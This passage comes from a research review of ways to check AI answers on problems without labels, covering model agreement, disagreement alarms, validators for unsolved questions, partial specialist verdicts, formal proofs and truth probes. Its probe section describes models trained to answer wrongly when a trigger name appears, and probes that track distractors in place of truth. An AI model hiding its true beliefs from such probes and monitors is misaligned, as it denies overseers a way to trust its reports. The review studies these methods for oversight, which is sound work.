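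But the mistakes were not very scattered. On charts where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which would put the threshold between 67% and 75%. Half of those charts had a lower L and so needed a higher threshold, and a safe threshold would have to be high enough for the worst of them. An estimate from eight answers is also rough and tends to exaggerate the leading answer's true share. Applying the threshold to real charts would mean assuming that mistakes there are at least as scattered as on the generated ones.

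Khanbayov and Kurban then trained one of the models on its own most common answers, without using the correct ones. The accuracy of its majority answer fell in all five runs, by 4 to 21 points on the kinds of chart used in training and by 10 to 27 points on other kinds. On those other kinds, the model's answers also agreed with one another more after training. Where its usual answer had been wrong, training made it give that answer more consistently. With a single drawing, accuracy on the training charts rose in two runs, by a point or less. An earlier study of natural images reported gains from a similar method, so consensus training is not always harmful, but agreement after such training is poor evidence that it worked.

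### Favorable results from a panel of models

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports some of the best evidence for agreement. Four models from different developers each solved a problem once, without seeing one another's work.

| Test | Unanimous answers that were correct | Problems where all four gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 76.9% | 3.0% |
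| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 70.2% | 14.3% |

On MATH-500, the panel was unanimous on 85% of the problems, so the high accuracy did not come from answering only a few. Asking several models also worked much better than asking one model repeatedly. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, four models answering once each got 70% right, while the majority answer of a single model asked 32 times got 43%. The panel still gained 12.5 to 16.7 points on that test when Liu compared it with repeated answers from equally accurate models. The correlation between errors was 0.68 when one model answered repeatedly, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between families.

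The mathematics results fit the condition that mistakes be scattered, since the answers were mostly numbers or formulas. However, both tests are public, so the models may have agreed on some answers because they had memorized them.

The science result is less certain than it looks because the percentages come from only 26 unanimous answers, 20 of them correct. The panel also got just 37% of all the GPQA questions right, which is low for models of this generation, and a problem with the test set-up could have produced some of the shared errors. In the cases Liu examined, the models had followed the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks normally use. Models from different developers can easily share such a habit.

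Liu also got better results than Khanbayov and Kurban from training on consensus. Smaller models trained on a panel's agreed answers gained most of what they would have gained from correct labels. One likely reason is that the consensus came from other models, so training did not simply reinforce each model's own mistakes.

### Alarms based on disagreement

Disagreement supports firmer conclusions than agreement does. If two judges give different verdicts on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time. Together they have made at least 30 mistakes, so at least one judge has made 15 or more and is at most 85% accurate on these questions. If the task requires every judge to be at least 90% accurate on them, at least one must fall short.

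*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops this idea for questions with any fixed set of answers. The method considers every possible split of correct answers, such as 60 yes and 40 no. For each split, it checks whether all the judges could meet the required accuracy, given the answers they gave. If no split allows this, the alarm goes off. The totals of each judge's answers can be enough to trigger it. If one judge approves 80 of 100 solutions and another approves 40, they must disagree on at least 40, so at least one of them is at most 80% accurate.

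The alarm gives no false positives as long as the questions have correct answers, but it does not identify which judge is at fault. It also does not go off when judges agree. *No-Knowledge Alarms* and *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025) both emphasize that judges who agree completely could all be right or all be wrong. *Logical Consistency* suggests applying the same reasoning to human experts. Instead of reporting only that the people who wrote an answer key agreed 80% of the time, researchers could work out the highest accuracy that all of them could have had.

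### Comparing models on target problems

A second model is a better check on an easy-to-hard method if it was trained in a different way, preferably without the same easy labels. If two reward models learn from the same easy solutions and both come to prefer tidy ones, they will agree on tidy but wrong solutions to the target problems, and their agreement will be almost no evidence that the method works. Giving them different examples from the same source may not help much. When Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the data, the correlation between the probes' errors fell by only 0.04 with one kind of probe and did not fall with the other.

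Researchers could first measure how often the two models share mistakes on the hardest problems that experts can label. Suppose each model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is right 86% of the time, a small improvement on one model alone. These figures apply to the target problems only if the accuracies and the correlation stay the same there. The correlation may well rise if the models rely on the same misconceptions.

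A sudden increase in disagreement on the target problems would be a useful warning, because it raises the minimum number of errors. It would not necessarily mean that the easy-to-hard method had failed, since the second model may be making the mistakes, especially if it is less capable, as Kim and colleagues' results on grading suggest. As in an audit of an answer key, experts could start with the disagreements and also check a sample of the agreed answers. Even if they can't settle those answers, they may recognize a convention or an unsupported assumption that both models used.

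Researchers can also learn more from agreement by asking models for more than a verdict. Two models that both call a proof "invalid" may have different reasons, and one or both may be mistaken. If they independently flag the same step among fifty as faulty, their agreement is much less likely to be a coincidence. A shared misconception could still lead both to that step, but people then have a specific claim to check.

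## Unsolved questions, partial verdicts and answers that arrive later

Consistency and agreement checks only compare a model's answers with other answers. To learn whether an answer to a target problem is true, researchers need a verdict from outside the models. People can sometimes give a partial verdict, even on a question none of them can solve, and some problems that nobody can label today will have known answers later.

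### Five hundred questions without answers

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. One question is how large the volume of a polyhedron can be if its edges have a total length of 1.

The search began with about 3 million unanswered questions on 80 sites. Simple rules narrowed these to 33,916 that were at least two years old, had no answers at all and had many views and votes. One language model then attempted each question. Another judged whether the question was clear and objective, how likely the attempt was to be right, and how likely it was that an expert could solve the question. This left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose the final 500.

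These filters select for questions that people care about, but they don't guarantee that the questions are hard. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some may be unsolved only because they got too little attention. The difficulty scores were also a model's estimates, made without access to the answers.

With no answer key, Nie and colleagues built *validators*, sequences of prompts that ask a model to look for reasons to reject an answer. In the main pipeline, the model first works out what question the answer seems to address and compares it with the real one. It then checks for errors of fact, arithmetic and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each stage uses three judgments, all of which must be favorable.

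To measure how well the validators worked, the researchers needed questions with known answers. They took 500 from Humanity's Last Exam, although its answer key contains errors, and had each of five models answer 100 of them. About 65 of the 500 answers were correct. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the validator accepts.

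| Validator | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 21.6% | 13.3% | 90.8% |
| o3, simple prompt | 58.1% | 20.7% | 78.5% |
| o3, main pipeline | 81.7% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro pipelines, both must accept | 85.4% | 40.0% | 24.6% |
| Rejecting every answer, for comparison | 87.0% | none accepted | 0% |

The two-model validator had the best precision. Its percentages imply that it accepted 40 answers, 16 of them correct, and rejected the other 49 correct answers. Its accuracy looks good only because most of the answers were wrong. Extra strictness did not reliably help. When the o3 pipeline used five judgments per stage instead of three, its precision fell to 26.2% and its recall to 25.4%.

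Nie and colleagues tested whether a poor validator can still rank models in the right order. They ranked five models with six validators, and four of the models came first under at least one. The strongest validator, the o3 pipeline, matched the true ranking, but the researchers knew it was the strongest only because they had the answers. The simpler validators also tended to overrate models from their own developer, a bias that the o3 pipeline largely removed.

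### Validating the validators

The original problem therefore applies to UQ's validators too. They are meant for questions without answers, but researchers can test them only on questions with answers. To try to narrow this gap, Nie and colleagues collected 30 more Stack Exchange questions that met the same criteria but had known answers. The validators' accuracy on these followed much the same pattern as on Humanity's Last Exam. This is encouraging, but 30 questions is a small sample, and questions that someone has answered may differ from questions that nobody has.

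Precision is especially unlikely to carry over, because it depends on the share of answers that are correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the o3 pipeline accepted about 34% of the correct answers and 11% of the wrong ones. If it accepted answers at the same rates on unsolved questions, but only 2% of those answers were correct, it would accept about 7 correct answers and 111 wrong ones out of 1,000. Its precision would fall from 31% to 6%.

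At least one model's answer passed the main pipeline for 144 of the 500 unsolved questions. People were able to check 91 of those 144 and found a correct answer to 10 (11%). The true share may be higher, because showing that an answer is wrong is easier than showing that it is right, so failures are probably overrepresented among the checked questions. Many of the wrong answers passed the pipeline despite citing references that do not exist.

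Those checks covered only answers that had passed. In a smaller test, reviewers judged 100 answers to 25 of the questions, including rejected ones. They agreed with the validator on 98, but because only one of the 100 answers was correct, a validator that rejected everything would have agreed with them on 99.

Even so, ten solved questions are an achievement for the models of 2025, and the validators spared people from reading thousands of bad answers. But the project seems to have stalled for lack of human reviewers. By June 2026, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* still listed ten solved questions and nine models, none of them from 2026. GPT-5 had passed the validator on 88 questions, more than any other model, but people had confirmed none of its answers. This may be only because nobody had checked them, since UQ still marked one answer from August 2025 as needing human verification.

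*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* proposes a different rule for questions like these. The rule accepts an answer if no critic can produce a verified flaw within a fixed budget. Confirming that one line of a proof divides by zero is much easier than judging the whole proof, so the rule makes better use of human reviewers. However, an answer may also pass because the critics were weak, and measuring how many flaws they miss requires answers with known flaws.

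### Ruling out one wrong option

Specialists can sometimes say that an answer is wrong without knowing which one is right. A cardiologist who can't identify a patient's disease may still be sure it is not a heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from partial verdicts like this.

Suppose each question has K options, exactly one of them correct. For each question, a specialist rules out one of the K − 1 wrong options, chosen at random. Let A be the model's unknown accuracy and q the share of questions on which it avoids the ruled-out option. When the model is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, so it has a 1/(K − 1) chance of having picked the one the specialist ruled out. The share of questions on which it picks the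 ruled-out option is therefore

$$1-q=\frac{1-A}{K-1}$$

Solving for A gives

$$A=(K-1)q-(K-2)$$

For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each and avoids the ruled-out option on 900, so q is 0.9. The other 100 answers are known errors and should be about a third of all its errors, so it has made about 300 errors, and its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The estimate applies to the whole set and doesn't show which of the 900 answers are right.

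Each partial verdict contains less information than an ordinary label. Yin and colleagues calculate that matching the reliability of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many partial verdicts. In the example, the factor is 1 + 2/0.7, or about 3.86, so matching 100 ordinary labels takes about 386 partial verdicts. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, the factor is 71.

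The formula assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. Yin and colleagues ensure this by choosing a specialist at random for each question and asking only whether the answer belongs to that specialist's field. If the specialist says yes, the question gets an ordinary label; otherwise it gets a partial verdict.

If specialists could choose which option to rule out, they would probably pick the most obviously wrong one, which the model is also likely to avoid. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 70%, but when it is wrong, it picks the ruled-out option a tenth of the time instead of a third. Then q rises to 0.97 and the estimated accuracy to 91%.

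Specialists' mistakes also affect the estimate. If 5% of their verdicts wrongly rule out the correct option, and the model is as accurate on those questions as on the rest, the estimate falls from 70% to 61%.

Yin and colleagues tested the formula on two tasks that resemble divided expertise: sorting medical abstracts by type of disease, and sorting Japanese companies' financial reports into 16 industries. The second task used an original set of 496 reports and an extended set of 3,269. The table compares estimates of the same model's accuracy. The combined estimate gives more weight to whichever kind of label is more reliable.

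| Task | Ordinary labels only | Partial verdicts only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| Financial reports, original set | 19.4% | 10.8% | 18.0% |
| Financial reports, extended set | 21.7% | 26.6% | 22.6% |

The medical estimates agree closely. On the original financial set, the estimate from partial verdicts had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so it was nearly useless on its own. This fits the formula, which requires many more verdicts when there are many options and the model is usually wrong.

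Yin and colleagues generated the partial verdicts in these tests from existing answer keys, without doctors or financial analysts, so the results confirm the statistics but don't show that specialists can reliably rule out options. In another experiment, they used partial verdicts to guide an automatic search for better ways of organizing AI agents. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on three tests, but the researchers scored the search in two ways and reported whichever did better.

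This technique could measure an easy-to-hard method's accuracy on problems too broad for any one expert, but it would take many verdicts. If two methods answered separate sets of four-option questions, researchers would need about 2,400 verdicts per method to distinguish 75% accuracy from 70%, requiring the difference to be twice its standard error. With ordinary labels, they would need about 640 per method.

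Partial verdicts are also limited to what the specialists collectively know. If all the specialists judged the same question, they would rule out every wrong option and so identify the right one. Asking only one saves work, but the verdicts don't help when the specialists share a misconception or the correct answer is not among the options.

### Waiting for the answer

For some target problems, researchers can finalize a method, record its answers and score them after an event has happened or a laboratory has run an experiment. Because the labels do not exist when the answers are recorded, nobody can have tuned the method on them and the model cannot have memorized them. This removes two of the main weaknesses of tests with withheld expert labels.

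Checking a model's forecasts requires many events, because a single event can't show whether 70% was the right probability. Even if a model is right to give each of 100 independent events a 70% chance, the number that happen can easily be anywhere from 61 to 79. If the events all depend on the same election, researchers may learn little more from them than from one event.

Developers may also replace the model while researchers wait for an answer. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, suggest using research that was unfinished when the model's training data ended but has since been completed. For example, a model whose data ends in 2025 hasn't seen results from 2026, so researchers can score its predictions of them immediately. Models with earlier cutoffs are weaker, but there is more finished research to test them on.

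The proposal would let researchers compare easy-to-hard methods directly. They could train copies of a model on different easy tasks, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and see which copy does best on the completed research. They could also give a model the notes and code from a half-finished project and compare its next steps with the original team's. Another suggestion is to test predictions about groups of related events, because combining evidence that shares the same assumptions is one of the judgments Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to get wrong. They do not report results from any of these tests.

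Completed research is attractive because it includes fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies, that no program can check. But the researchers' conclusions may be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, a nonexistent medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted. A test based on those physicists' conclusions would have marked a correct answer wrong.

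Finished projects are also an unrepresentative sample. Teams are more likely to complete and publish work on problems that turned out to be manageable, so the test may leave out the problems most like the target ones. Results can also leak, since a model with web access could look them up, and an early draft or talk may have been in its training data even if the final paper was not.

### Proofs that a computer can check

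A formal proof can provide a much more reliable label than a published conclusion. The Riemann hypothesis was still a target problem on 19 November 2026, but two days later it had one of the best-tested labels in mathematics.

However, a Lean proof is a correct label only if its formal statement matches the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example where they differ. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a careless version stated for all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

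Lean code can also prove less than a paper claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a researcher who used every Lean file as a label for a correct result would count about 38 unchecked results as proved.

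The Riemann proof passed stricter tests. Its formal statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Levent Alpöge's proof established exactly that statement, and dozens of people compiled the code. Lean has had a bug that threatened the reliability of its checks, but two of the other programs that accepted the proof have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

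The verdict came before a full explanation in ordinary mathematical language. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that a separate set of checks finished on 21 November without errors. Rubinstein's readable guide to the proof was then still a 265-page draft, which reduced the hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses without proving any of them outright.

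### What a late answer can validate

The certified proof confirms that the Riemann hypothesis is true. It also shows that Claude could find a proof with Alpöge's guidance. But it validates an easy-to-hard method only if that method selected or judged the proof before it was checked. The checking programs verified that the proof was correct, and they would have accepted it even if it had come from a lucky guess.

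To validate a reward model trained on easy proofs, researchers would have to record its scores before anyone knew which proofs were correct. Suppose it scores one attempted proof for each of 100 open problems, and later checks show that 20 of the proofs are correct. If 16 of those are among the 20 it scored highest, it can recognize correct proofs well beyond the problems it trained on, whereas 4 would be no better than chance.

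If the easy-to-hard method trained the model that wrote the proofs, the checks would show how many problems that model can solve, but not how much the method contributed. To measure that contribution, researchers would also have to give the same problems to a copy of the model that wasn't trained with the method.

The record must include failures. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. The published papers are strong evidence of capability, but they can't show how well the model distinguishes its correct proofs from its wrong ones. To measure that, researchers would need its confidence in every attempt, including those OpenAI left out. Three of the papers, none of which came with Lean code, have already been retracted because of a sign error. If a model had approved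 those papers for release, the retractions would count against its judgment.

Late answers also tend to come from problems whose solutions are easy to check. Epoch AI's *open problems* collects unsolved mathematical problems, each with a program written to test proposed solutions. According to *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch AI does not rely on Lean, partly because nobody can predict how much work it would take to formalize an unknown solution. When a program accepts an AI system's solution, a mathematician must still confirm it before Epoch AI counts it in its main results.

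Developers can buy access to these programs, and OpenAI has done so. A developer that used them to choose between training methods would be tuning on the labels, as Wen and colleagues' agents did with their scoring server. The collection also includes only problems for which someone can write a checking program before knowing the solution. This excludes many of the judgments people most want help with, such as whether a new AI system is safe to release.

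## Evidence from inside the model

Most of the evidence so far comes from models' answers. Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. This works on target problems too, because recording those numbers requires no answer key.

### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, called *activations*. Llama-3.1-8B, which many of these experiments use, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer.

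The simplest kind of *probe*, or classifier trained on activations, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. To build a truth probe, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They then adjust the weights until true statements score high and false ones score low. The weights define a direction in activation space, often called a truth direction. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

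A probe can show that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers intervene by changing some activations and watching the output. For example, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate groups of components for the units, tens and hundreds digits of a sum. Suppose a model is about to answer 347, and researchers copy in the tens group's activations from a sum whose answer is 582. The answer 387 becomes much more likely, while the other two digits hardly change.

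### Three claims behind the hope

The hope is that a single mechanism produces true answers on easy problems and also runs on hard ones. If so, people might trust an easy-to-hard method on target problems without labels. This argument depends on three claims:

1. The representation of truth found on easy problems is also present on hard ones. Researchers can test this by training a probe on easy problems and applying it to hard problems with known answers.
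2. The method reads or reinforces that representation, and not something that merely goes along with truth on easy problems. Testing this takes problems where the two come apart.
3. The representation causes the output. Researchers can test this by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

The claim about causes matters to people who rely on the model's answer, because a truth representation that doesn't affect the answer can't help them. Those who rely on the probe's score don't need the claim, since a probe may be right even when the model's answer is wrong. Researchers can also run interventions on problems without labels, whereas the other two tests need known answers and so work only on stand-in problems.

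### Probes on models trained to answer wrongly

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe trained on easy problems still works on harder problems that the model answers incorrectly. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob's mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They used eight base models and 12 datasets, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

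The researchers called the easiest quarter of each dataset easy and the hardest quarter hard. They trained probes only on Alice's easy problems and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The weak baseline was a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels, and the ceiling was a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The baseline had an average AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best easy-trained probe reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between them. When the test problems were no harder than those in training, the best probe recovered 89%.

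Results varied widely around the average. The same type of probe recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on science questions. On questions about capital cities, the gap recovered was −1.03, but this means little because the baseline and ceiling were only 0.04 apart.

In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are nearly always the same, so a probe could learn either one. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer even in Bob's prompts, while some probes on later layers tracked Bob's mistakes. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on the training distribution as the best layer's probe. Researchers can apply this rule without labels for the hard problems.

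These results are good evidence that a model can represent the truth while giving a wrong answer, and that a probe trained on easy problems can often recover that truth. But the conditions favored the probes. Training had taught the models correct answers under Alice's name, which would be impossible for target problems because their answers are unknown. The hard problems also came from the same datasets as the easy ones, and in the addition task they were hard only because the numbers were larger.

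### Truth directions on harder statements

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, made their statements harder in steps. They started with statements that place one city in one country, then added negation, then joined two statements with "and", and finally used claims about lists, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany". A second series used equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations.

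In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the simplest statements also worked on negated and joined ones, but did much worse on lists of five or six cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the truth that the easy-trained probe missed. Two-city lists may have been a poor choice of easy task, because a model can judge a claim about two cities by checking each one, without counting.

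In arithmetic, probes trained on equations with one operation did worse on equations with two and worse still on those with three. The model may not have worked out the answer by the point where the researchers recorded its activations, since with one form of prompt, even a probe trained on three-operation equations scored only 0.59. The researchers did not test whether the model could judge these equations correctly, so the results don't show whether the probe failed or the model lacked the capability.

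The negated statements show how easily a probe can learn a correlate of truth. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind, but almost always wrong on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". A probe that only detected whether a city and a country belong together would give the same results. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

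The harder statements that Poulis and colleagues used were also longer, so length may explain some of the decline. They tested models with at most 9 billion parameters. Larger models, or models that reason in writing before they judge a statement, may behave differently.

Difficulty is another possible correlate of truth. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, found that probes trained on 60 models could predict human difficulty ratings, with a correlation of about 0.88 on one set of competition mathematics problems. If the harder statements in an easy training set are more often false, a truth probe may partly learn difficulty. It would then tend to score target problems as false because they are hard.

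Even if intervening on a direction changes a model's answers or makes them more accurate, that direction may not represent truth. When Lugoloobi and Russell pushed activations toward "easier", the model's accuracy improved. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) strengthened the parts of a model that respond to easy problems and weakened those that respond to hard ones, and the model then rated problems as easier.

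### Searching for truth without labels

*Contrast-consistent search*, or CCS, trains a truth probe without labels. It turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe assigns each version a probability of being true, which we can call p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity small:

$$\text{loss} = \left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

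The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes hedging, since a probe could otherwise answer 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. This is a consistency check used as a training goal. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so researchers usually use a few labels to decide.

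*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced the method and found that it sometimes did well after training on a single pair. Simpler techniques that look for the largest differences between the two versions also found directions that correlated with truth. The paper took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature inside language models.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues objected that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent, which may not be truth. They proved that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, a probe that tracks it can achieve the lowest possible loss. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 when a question mentions an animal, and do the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for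 every question. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a weighted sum can represent it.

Farquhar and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the prompt said what a character named Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that more sophisticated methods will also have difficulty distinguishing what a model knows from what it represents a character as believing.

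The two papers' results are compatible. Truth may be the most prominent feature in a clean dataset, and CCS then finds it. But nobody can check whether truth is the most prominent feature in a set of target problems. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to remove distracting features by adjusting the activations before training. Canavan and colleagues later tried this technique and concluded that it did not meaningfully change their results.

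Training on the hard problems without labels may even do harm. In the quirky models, CCS probes recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues trained them on Alice's easy problems, but only 15% when the training set included all the problems, Bob's hard ones among them. CCS did have the advantage that its probes rarely tracked Bob's mistakes.

### Stress tests of easy-trained and unsupervised probes

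*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a direct comparison of these approaches. The easy-to-hard method was a probe trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The others included CCS, similar probes trained without labels, and ways of prompting the model. The researchers tested each method under three conditions likely to occur with target problems.

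The first condition was a distracting feature. The methods had to identify correct solutions to school mathematics problems when the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. With political statements, nearly every method's verdicts matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, even though the question in the prompt was about accuracy. The only exceptions were certain combinations of many probes.

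The second condition was unbalanced data. Someone looking for malicious computer commands will mostly have harmless examples, so the researchers used training sets in which 99% or 100% of the commands were safe. Only the easy-trained probe had an AUROC above 0.75, and it reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model. The imbalance could not affect this probe because it never used the unbalanced data. With an 8-billion-parameter model it scored only 0.67, although CCS had reached 0.75 on balanced data.

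For the third condition, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political opinions, which have no factual answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. They measured what share of the spread in scores came from the mathematics, where 50% means a method was equally confident about both. Every easy-to-hard and unsupervised method stayed below 60%, including some that judged the mathematics well. One prompting method marked all the liberal answers as correct.

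Combining the easy-trained and unsupervised approaches sometimes helped, as did combining many probes, but no technique was reliable under all three conditions. Using probes from several models may not help much, since Gorbett and colleagues found that probes' errors were correlated across models at least as strongly as errors in the models' answers.

The tests covered probes and prompting but not methods that retrain the model, so they don't show whether Sun and colleagues' reward models have the same weaknesses. The mixture of mathematics and politics was also artificial enough that some methods simply separated the two subjects. The strongest evidence against easy-trained probes is therefore their failure on the political statements, where the distraction was already part of the data.

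### Changes of mechanism on harder problems

A *circuit* is a small part of a model's network that can do a task largely by itself. Researchers find one by measuring how much each connection affects the answer and keeping the most important ones. To test the circuit, they replace the activations in the rest of the network with activations from a different prompt. A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit favors the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 means it does no better than the model does when the circuit's activations are replaced too.

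Addition shows how hard it can be to say whether a mechanism has changed. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) found one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B for sums like 10 + 50 and another for sums like 10 + 30 + 20. Each contained 5% of the model's connections. The two-number circuit had a faithfulness of 0.90 on three-number sums, the same as the three-number circuit. Of all the connections in either circuit, however, only 36% were in both, whereas two circuits found on separate halves of the same data typically shared 58%. The mechanism therefore carried over from two numbers to three when judged by what the circuits can do, but partly changed when judged by which connections they use.

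Other tasks showed clearer changes. In one, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit for sentences with two people scored only 0.57 on sentences with three, while the three-person circuit scored 0.98 on both. A circuit found on easy problems may therefore miss what the model needs for harder ones. Across 136 pairs of task variants, both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

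Searching for one circuit on easy and hard problems together would not help, because a single circuit with a high score can contain two different mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition with a task about which object is in which box, they found a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. But the circuits found on each task separately scored only 0.12 and −0.17 on the other task.

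A change of mechanism may come with a drop in accuracy. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied a 2-billion-parameter model adding two numbers of one to eight digits each. The 64 combinations of lengths fell into about five families, with similar circuits within each family. Accuracy declined smoothly within a family but dropped sharply between some of them, for example when one of two six-digit numbers grew to seven digits. Sometimes, swapping the order of a long number and a short one changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The number of families depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same, and with a looser standard Sun found only one.

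But a model can also keep the same mechanism and get more answers wrong. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) studied models that write sums from left to right, one digit at a time. To write the first digit, a model must know whether the later columns will produce a carry. The paper found evidence that the models look only one column ahead. In 147 + 293, the middle digits add up to 13, so there must be a carry and the first digit is 4. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the carry depends on the last column. A model that doesn't look that far has to guess between 3 and 4.

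With random digits, the middle column of a two-number sum adds up to 9 one time in ten. The first digit then has to be guessed, so this rule gets it right 95% of the time. With four numbers, larger carries are possible and the first digit has to be guessed 30% of the time, which lowers the rule's accuracy to 85%. Baeumel and colleagues give slightly higher figures, 97% and 88%, because they treat every possible column total as equally likely. On two-number sums, the models they tested got the first digit right 95% to 98% of the time, and their mistakes were concentrated where the middle digits added up to 9.

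Someone comparing the models' internal workings on two-number and four-number sums might correctly find no change. But they would be wrong to conclude that the answers were equally reliable, because the rule was only approximately right to begin with. Conversely, the models use different circuits for sentences with two people and sentences with three, yet each circuit supports the right answer on its own kind of sentence. Checking whether the mechanism has changed can therefore help locate errors, but it can't replace testing whether the mechanism is correct.

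### What a probe measures on a target problem

Even a probe that works on every labeled tier may measure something other than truth. Consider a false claim in three situations:

| | Easy problem | Hard problem that misleads labelers | Hard problem that also misleads the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | false | false | false |
| What the model believes | false | false | true |
| What a labeler would say | false | true | true |

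On easy problems, probes that track the truth, the model's belief or a labeler's verdict all give the same answers, so results on those problems don't show which kind of probe training has produced. Researchers can rule out some of these possibilities with questions that laypeople usually get wrong and experts get right. If a probe trained on easy labels agrees with the experts, it is probably not predicting what a layperson would say. It could still be predicting what an expert would say, and experts may be wrong on the hard problems too. A probe that perfectly measured the model's belief would also be wrong whenever the model was.

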